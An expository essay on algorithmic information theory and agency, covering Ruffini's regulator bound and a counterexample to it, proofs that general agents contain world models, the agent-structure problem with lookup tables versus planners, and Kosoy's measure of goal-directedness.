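If a world outputs 1,000 random bits when left alone and only zeros when regulated, the gap is about 1,000 bits. Like Conant and Ashby's entropy, this score depends on how simple the output is, not on whether the regulator reached its goal. A room that stays at exactly 5 °C has as simple a temperature record as one that stays at exactly 20 °C.

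Now suppose we observe the regulated output x and want to infer which pair of programs produced it. Each pair starts with a weight of 2^(−K(W,R)). We discard every explanation that doesn't produce x and rescale the weights of the rest to add up to at most 1. Ruffini proves that the resulting posterior weight of any single pair with gap Δ satisfies

weight of (W,R) ≤ C × 2^(I(W;R)) × 2^(−Δ),

where I(W;R) is the information the two programs share and C is a constant.

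The proof uses three facts. By the coding theorem, the programs that output x have a combined weight of about 2^(−K(x)), so a pair that produces x has a posterior weight of about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)). By the definition of shared information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − I(W;R). Finally, K(W) is at least K(x) + Δ, minus a constant, because the world's program is enough to reproduce the unregulated output. Together, these give the bound with an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)), which Ruffini drops because it is at most 1.

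With a gap of 1,000 bits, a pair that shares nothing therefore has a weight of at most about 2^(−1,000).

### A world with an off switch

Ruffini then concludes that the total posterior probability of all pairs (W, R) that share at most Δ − k bits is at most a constant times 2^(−k). If this were true, a regulator that produced a gap of 1,000 bits would almost certainly share close to 1,000 bits with the world.

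The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because a huge number of pairs with tiny weights can still have a large total weight. For any string z of 1,000 bits, we can build a world that outputs z unless the regulator's first signal is 1, in which case it outputs only zeros. A regulator that always sends 1 keeps the output at zeros without knowing anything about z.

For most choices of z, the gap is about 1,000 bits. The regulator is only a few bits long, so it can't share more than a few bits of information with the world. The pair takes 1,000 + c bits to describe, where c is the length of some fixed code, so its weight is at least about 2^(−1,000−c). This agrees with the theorem. But there are 2^1,000 possible strings z, each giving a different world, so together these pairs have a weight of at least about 2^(−c).

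That total doesn't depend on the length of the output. With a million bits instead of 1,000, each pair has a far smaller weight, but there are proportionally more pairs. Ruffini's conclusion is false because it requires the total to fall towards zero as the gap grows. If we also know that the unregulated output is complex, we can discard pairs whose unregulated output is simple, which only increases the share of pairs with an off switch.

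Other pairs do share information. Suppose the world combines each bit of z with the regulator's signal, outputting 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and the regulator sends z. This also produces only zeros, and the two programs share about 1,000 bits. Each such pair takes 1,000 + c′ bits to describe, for some other constant c′, and there are again 2^1,000 of them. The odds between the two explanations are about 2^(c − c′) to 1 however large the gap is, so a larger gap gives no further reason to prefer the explanation with shared information.

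In an appendix, Ruffini acknowledges that a single pair of runs, one with the regulator and one without, can't prove that W and R share information, and offers the probabilistic analysis as the remedy. The appendix also describes a world that goes quiet when the regulator sends zeros. The null regulator sends zeros too, so the gap is zero. Changing the trigger from zeros to a 1 produces the counterexample.

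The journal version of Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (*Entropy*, February 2026) repeats the conclusion about all pairs and doesn't discuss how many low-information pairs there are. Later work relies on the stronger reading. An essay on Ruffini's site Kolmogorov Theory states that a regulator that compresses the world's output "must share" information with it. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) uses the theorem to conclude that such a regulator carries a model of what it regulates.

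### When a regulator does need information

The information a regulator needs depends on how hard it is to trigger a simple output, which can have little to do with the gap. Three worlds that each output 1,000 random bits when left alone show the difference:

| What makes the output simple | Gap | Information the regulator must share |
|---|---|---|
| An opening signal of 1 | about 1,000 bits | about 0 |
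| A random 100-bit code | about 1,000 bits | about 100 bits |
| Matching every output bit | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits |

The world with the code is a lock, so the regulator has to contain the code. In all three cases, the amount of information the regulator needs is close to −log of the probability that a regulator flipping coins would succeed, as in Epstein's theorem for the labyrinth.

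Ruffini's appendix also identifies a condition under which the regulator must share information. If anyone who knows the world's program and its output can work out the regulator's program, then

K(x) ≥ K(R) − I(W;R), to logarithmic precision.

If a 1,000-bit regulator of this kind reduces the output to 10 bits, it must share about 990 bits of information with the world. This conclusion doesn't require weighing possible explanations. An off switch violates the condition because many different regulators produce the same zeros.

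LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion about the information that flows through a regulator while it operates. They show that a regulator needs this information if the challenges it faces are unpredictable, require different responses, and can't affect the output by another route. An off switch removes the second condition, because the same response then works for every z. They also show that the information isn't sufficient, by constructing two controllers with identical information flows, one that succeeds and one that fails. A thermostat with its wires crossed, for instance, has all the information it needs but heats the room when it is already too hot.

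### Many goals instead of one

An off switch helps with only one goal. An agent that can achieve many different goals in the same environment may need to know much more about it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must have an internal model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model, because the world is its own best model.

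The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). The agent sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. A world model is a list of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, on the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is its depth. A composite goal offers a choice of sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The agent is a deterministic function from the history and the goal to the next action. It has failure rate δ up to depth d if, for every goal of depth at most d, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best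 possible chance.

### Reading the probabilities off the agent's choices

To estimate one probability p = P(s′|s,a), Richens and colleagues ask the agent to choose between two bets. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes the goals in detail. For a whole number k, the agent must do one of the following:

- start with the action "up", then try a in state s n times and land in s′ at most k times;
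- start with the action "down", then try a in state s n times and land in s′ more than k times.

The agent can always return to s for another try, so the number of landings in s′ is like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Nothing the agent does later can improve these odds, so its first action shows which bet is better according to what it has stored about the environment. A perfect agent plays down when k is small and up when k is large. It switches near k = np, so dividing the switching point by n gives an estimate of p.

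Suppose p is 0.3 and n is 100. A perfect agent plays down for every k up to 29 and up from 30 onwards, so the estimate is 30/100. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance is at least 80% of the other's, which happens only at k = 29 and k = 30. The estimate is one more than the largest k at which the agent plays down, divided by n, so it is 0.29, 0.30 or 0.31.

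In general, the two chances add up to 1, so the agent can choose the worse bet only if that bet has a chance of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, this requires k to be close to np, and the error in the estimate is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

Each try adds two steps to the goal, so the depth is d = 2n + 1. Richens and colleagues state the same bound in terms of d: √( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ). In the example, the error is at most 0.051.

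Even a poor agent must encode an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. If an agent maintains only 1% of the best possible chance of success over 8,400 tries, it reveals an event's probability of p = 0.3 to within 0.05. But the agent can still be ignorant of rare events. For p = 0.001, with 100 tries and a failure rate of 0.2, the error bound is 0.0035, which is larger than p.

This gives a lower bound on the length of the agent's program. Suppose an environment has 100 states and four actions, and each action in each state has a probability of working picked at random from 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. If an action fails, the agent stays where it is. The 400 probabilities contain about 1,268 bits of information. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 on goals with 150 tries reveals each probability to within 0.046, which is enough to identify them all. Its program must therefore contain about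 1,268 bits, minus a constant, even if the connections between states are already known. The agent can't learn these bits while pursuing the goal, because it has to choose a bet with its first action. If it learned them earlier, they count as part of the program it starts with.

An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't have to encode the probabilities. Suppose an agent wants to reach one of two possible next states. It chooses the same action whether its two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals don't usefully narrow the range of possible probabilities.

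In experiments, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. The method also recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumption about competence.

How widely the theorem applies depends mainly on whether capable agents have a low failure rate on goals like these. An agent might be excellent at repairing machines but bad at comparing bets about how often a tool will slip. The proof requires competence at only about n composite goals for each probability, but each goal includes a vast number of sequences. With 100 tries, there are more than 10^25 ways to land in s′ at most 30 times.

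Cifuentes reduces this to two sequences per goal. The agent chooses between landing in s′ on every one of r tries and never landing there in n tries, which shows whether p^r or (1 − p)^n is larger. Varying r gives an estimate of p with an error of order (log n)/n, which shrinks faster than 1/√n. However, with p = 0.3 and n = 100, even the better option has only about a three in 10^16 chance of success near the value of r where the agent's choice switches. The agent must still choose correctly between these very unlikely outcomes because its failure rate is measured relative to the best possible chance of success.

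### Can an agent hide its ignorance behind a coin?

An agent that picks between the two bets at random succeeds half the time, because their chances of success add up to 1. It therefore has a failure rate of at most 1/2 on all of Richens and colleagues' bets without knowing anything about p. A deterministic agent with the same failure rate would have to reveal p.

Cifuentes proves that randomising no longer hides p once the failure rate is below 1/2. If one bet has a chance of 1/2 + ε, the agent must choose it with probability at least

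1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

For δ = 0.2, this is above one half whenever the better bet has a chance above 62.5%. The agent's preference therefore still switches near k = np. One answer isn't enough to detect the preference, but anyone who can restart the agent can ask it the same question many times. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L/n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

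With p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.2, this is about 0.081, compared with 0.051 for a deterministic agent. So a randomised agent can have a less precise model, but it still needs one to be competent. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a simple randomised test uses well-known facts about arithmetic and the efficient deterministic test relies on deeper mathematics.

The result also holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same. After its opening action, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually reach every state and try a in s as many times as it needs to. It never finds out whether it succeeded, and the only knowledge it uses is which bet is better.

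Two features of the goals make this possible. First, they depend on the true states and not on what the agent observes. If all states look the same and the goals depend only on observations, an agent can be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Second, the goals have no deadline, so an agent can wander at random without doing worse. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if slow agents were penalized.

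## A table of answers and a program that plans

Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's choices alone, so their method would also work on a huge table that lists a good action for every history and goal. One could infer the environment's probabilities from the listed actions, even though the table doesn't make predictions or compare plans.

Researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents mathematically, want to know whether a system that behaves like an agent is probably built like one. They call this the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem*, by the research group Dovetail, mentions a short 2019 post on the idea by Scott Garrabrant. If systems that behave like agents are probably built like them, observers could put a bound on how agentic an AI system is by watching its behaviour. If not, some systems could perform reliably in many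 environments without being built like agents, and Dovetail argues that such systems would be less dangerous.

### What it means to be built like an agent

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) asks for a theorem about systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. The theorem should show that the probability that such a system contains a world model and a search process approaches 1 as the system grows larger or more powerful.

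A search process takes a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan. A world model takes observations and answers the search process's queries. Each must be a separate part of the system and exchange information with the rest only through these inputs and outputs. Wentworth gives no credit for proving that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, so Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators does not qualify.

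The word "robustly" excludes some easy counterexamples. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint suggests a virus that steers a whole population towards coughing without modelling anything. Adam Jermyn replies that immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines, so a virus that doesn't evolve can't keep steering the population.

Flint also questions whether a good agent needs separate parts for modelling and planning. Suppose a program starts with some plan and repeatedly draws a batch of possible world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the data, then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more influence to models with higher scores. In the long run, the program should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans, but its memory never contains a model of its overall beliefs. Flint accepts that this usually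 takes more computation, and says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must separate modelling and planning.

### A table with 1.4 million entries

A lookup table is the standard counterexample to the idea that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure. Suppose an agent receives one of four observations before each of ten actions. The table needs an entry for every possible sequence of observations. It doesn't need to list the agent's own past actions, because the earlier entries determine them. The number of entries is

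4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100.

If the entries are in a fixed order and the agent chooses between two actions each time, the table takes about 1.4 million bits, or 175 kilobytes. For an agent that acts 20 times, the table would need about 1.5 trillion entries.

A tiny program may behave the same way as the table. Suppose the table lists action 1 whenever the latest observation has occurred at least as often as any other, and action 0 otherwise. A few lines of code that keep four counts give the same 1,398,100 answers, and they still work after the tenth step.

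Dovetail's version of the problem therefore limits description length. In this thought experiment, we run every policy (a rule for choosing actions, whatever its inner workings) in every environment of some varied class, and keep only the policies that perform well and whose programs are within the limit. The limit has to be high enough to allow at least one planner, since otherwise there may be no good policies left. Dovetail conjectures that a policy's length, running time and performance together imply a minimum amount of agent structure. The conjecture is pre-formal, and a precise version would first need a definition of agent structure.

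### When a table has to be longer

Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) explains why a length limit should exclude large tables. Giving common actions shorter codewords makes a table smaller, but even with the most efficient code of this kind, it keeps growing with the number of entries. If the table has N entries and the frequencies of its actions have an entropy of H bits, it takes about N × H bits. A program that computes the answers from a rule has some fixed length L, so the table is longer once

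N × H > L.

Suppose a planner is 10,000 bits long and each step has four possible observations. If the table uses two actions equally often, H is 1, and the table becomes longer than the planner at seven steps. If one of the two actions appears in only 1% of the entries, H is about 0.08, and the table becomes longer than the planner at nine steps.

The argument assumes that a rule of fixed length produces the behaviour, but most tables have no such rule. If a table is filled in by coin tosses, for instance, almost certainly no program much shorter than the table can produce it.

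How quickly the table's information grows with each step also matters. Suppose all the entries are the same except for 100. A table covering ten steps then takes only about 1,500 bits, and each further step adds about 200, so the table stays shorter than the 10,000-bit planner for the first 52 steps.

The code for the table's entries uses only their frequencies, not any patterns among them. With unrestricted compression, a program can run a planner on every possible history, write down the answers, and then act by looking them up. This program is only slightly longer than the planner, so a length limit may not exclude it, but it does contain a planner. Under some versions of the conjecture, agent structure in the process that produced a table also counts, so a table that took a planner to write wouldn't be a counterexample.

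### Passing a limited number of tests

Nobody can test a complicated agent on every history, and it takes surprisingly few bits to pass a limited number of tests. Epstein (2019), in *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets*, considers a list P of n different inputs, each with a required answer of 0 or 1. Some program answers every possible input, gives all the required answers, and has a length of at most

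n + I(P;H), to logarithmic precision.

The program doesn't have to store the inputs, even if each is a history of a million bits. A function that flips a coin for every input gives all n required answers with probability 2^(−n). By the set theorem for locks, a deterministic function that always gives those answers can be described in about n bits. *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (2022) presents this result in machine learning terms, as a limit on the length of the shortest classifier that fits n samples.

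If a system passes 1,000 tests with two possible actions each, some program of about 1,000 bits also passes them all, unless the tests contain a lot of halting information. So we can't conclude that passing them takes a 10,000-bit planner. The 1,000-bit program may do nothing useful outside the tests. A program has to exploit some regularity in the answers only if its length in bits is much less than the number of answers it gets right.

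### Tables run out of entries

Another way to rule out tables is to enlarge the environment until a table has no entries for most of it. In 2026, a project in Dovetail's research fellowship proved a theorem of this kind about finite automata, the players with few states discussed earlier.

The theorem uses a sequence of environments, each containing all the earlier ones. A policy's performance in an environment is its chance of success summed over every pair of goal and starting state. Its robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger. The automaton reads the goal, the starting state and the history as a string of symbols, and its final state determines the action. A lookup table lists actions for finitely many strings and gives one default action for all others.

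For example, suppose each environment adds a new set of corridors. The first set has one sign per corridor, the second has two, and so on. There is one corridor for every possible sequence of signs pointing left or right, and a single wrong turn means failure. These are the numbers of corridors in which three policies succeed:

| Policy | Corridors with up to 10 signs | Corridors with up to 20 signs |
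|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 10 | 20 |
| Table for all corridors with up to 10 signs, otherwise turn left | 2,046 | 2,056 |
| Follow the signs | 2,046 | 2,097,150 |

The table never gets more than 2,036 corridors ahead of its default action. The general proof works the same way. Every string in the table includes a goal and a starting state, so a finite table covers only finitely many combinations. For all the others, the agent takes the default action at every step. The table therefore outperforms the default action by at most a constant.

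If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every default action, the policy must use at least two actions on infinitely many inputs each, so it can't be a table. A finite automaton can do this only if it contains loops that return it to earlier states.

The fellowship project's proof shows that the automaton must have either two different cycles or one cycle that passes through several states. The project concludes that there are at least two distinct cycles, which is true only if one cycle can count twice. For example, an automaton with two states that switches state after every symbol, and turns left in one state and right in the other, uses both actions on infinitely many inputs but has a single cycle.

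This is still very far from a planner. The policy that follows the signs needs only two states, one for each direction the latest sign can point. It has no map, makes no predictions and never compares options. The fellowship project acknowledges that its result is far from identifying agents. It suggests extending the theorem to more powerful machines, or finding environments in which robust success requires a world model or a search process.

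The result also depends on how we measure performance. If all the corridors with k signs together count for 2^(−k) of the total score, the table for up to ten signs loses less than 0.1% of the maximum, however many corridors are added. A large enough table can come as close to a perfect score as we like.

### How rare are equally good policies?

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a policy is from its behaviour alone. We choose a utility function U, which assigns a score to every possible course of events, and a universal distribution over environments based on some programming language M. We then draw a policy at random, with shorter programs more likely, and ask how often it does at least as well as the policy π that we are measuring. One version of the measure is the largest value, over all choices of U and M, of

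−log Pr(a random policy does at least as well as π) − K(U,M).

The first part is large if equally good policies are rare. The second part is needed because every policy perfectly achieves the goal of behaving exactly as it does. Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so interpreting the policy this way doesn't raise its score.

The comments on *PreDCA*, a post about one of Kosoy's proposals for aligning AI, explain why the random draw has to favour simple policies. If the draw were uniform over action sequences, the trivial policy of playing heads for a million rounds of matching pennies would score about a million, because only one sequence in 2^1,000,000 does the same and the goal "always play heads" takes only a few bits to describe. If the draw favours short programs, always playing heads is common and the score is close to zero.

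Kosoy slightly prefers another version, which replaces rarity with the length of the shortest policy π′ that does at least as well as π. It is the largest value, over all U and M, of

(smallest K(π′)) − K(U,M).

Kosoy interprets this as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Suppose a table of 1.4 million bits does no better than a 5,000-bit planner at some goal, and that U and M take 500 bits to describe. Then that goal gives the table a score of at most 4,500, however long the table is.

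Kosoy leaves open whether the two versions always agree to within a constant. The set theorem comes close to showing that they do. Let D be the set of policies that do at least as well as π for some fixed U and M. The negative logarithm of D's total weight measures how rare these policies are. *The Kolmogorov Birthday Paradox* (2022) states the theorem in a form that implies, for a finite D, that the length of the shortest policy in D exceeds this rarity by at most D's halting information, to logarithmic precision. The length also can't be much smaller than the rarity, since the shortest policy's own weight is part of the total. The theorem about a champion with many winners uses the same reasoning, because a large number of equally good players implies a short one.

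In a game with a fixed number of turns, if a program can calculate every policy's expected score exactly, it can also compute D from π and the goal. By the conservation law, D then has little halting information unless π or the goal has a lot of it. But Kosoy's definition involves a universal distribution over environments, which no program can compute, so D could contain a lot of halting information. The logarithmic terms are also larger than the constant Kosoy asks about, so the set theorem doesn't settle the question.

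### Short programs that plan and short programs that don't

Kosoy's measure depends only on behaviour, so a table and a planner that always choose the same actions get the same score. It can identify goal-directed behaviour but not what produces it.

An objection in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that a program can be a powerful planner and still get a low score, because brute-force planning is easy to describe. Hutter's AIXItl, for example, consists of fixed code and two numbers that limit its search. If a limit has no short description, we can round it up to a larger number that has one. The new planner will probably do at least as well, and its program contains little apart from the goal, so subtracting the length of the goal leaves only a small score. Kosoy agrees, and therefore regards this version as a toy model. A more realistic one would also count computing time.

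Brute-force search can be written as a short program, which is a reason to expect that a limit on program length will favour planners. If the environments are so varied that no simple rule works in all of them, searching for a good plan may be one of the shortest ways to succeed. But in a less varied class, a short program can succeed without planning. In mazes without loops, for example, a walker can always find the exit by following the left wall.

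Limits on running time, unlike limits on length, favor a table of answers, since looking up an answer is much faster than searching for one. Chess programs have long combined search with stored tables of openings and endgames. A theorem that limits only length may therefore not apply to systems that also have to be fast.

A length limit also depends on the programming language. A table of 1.4 million entries would take only a few bits in a language that had a built-in instruction for it. The constant by which program lengths can differ between two languages can therefore be as large as the table itself. This stops mattering only when the number of steps grows without limit, because a fixed language can't have every larger table built in.

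Kosoy's measure also changes by at most a constant when the language changes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contrasts this with an earlier intelligence measure by Legg and Hutter. Their measure is roughly a policy's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. This average lies in a fixed range, and changing the language can shift it so much that no useful guarantee remains.
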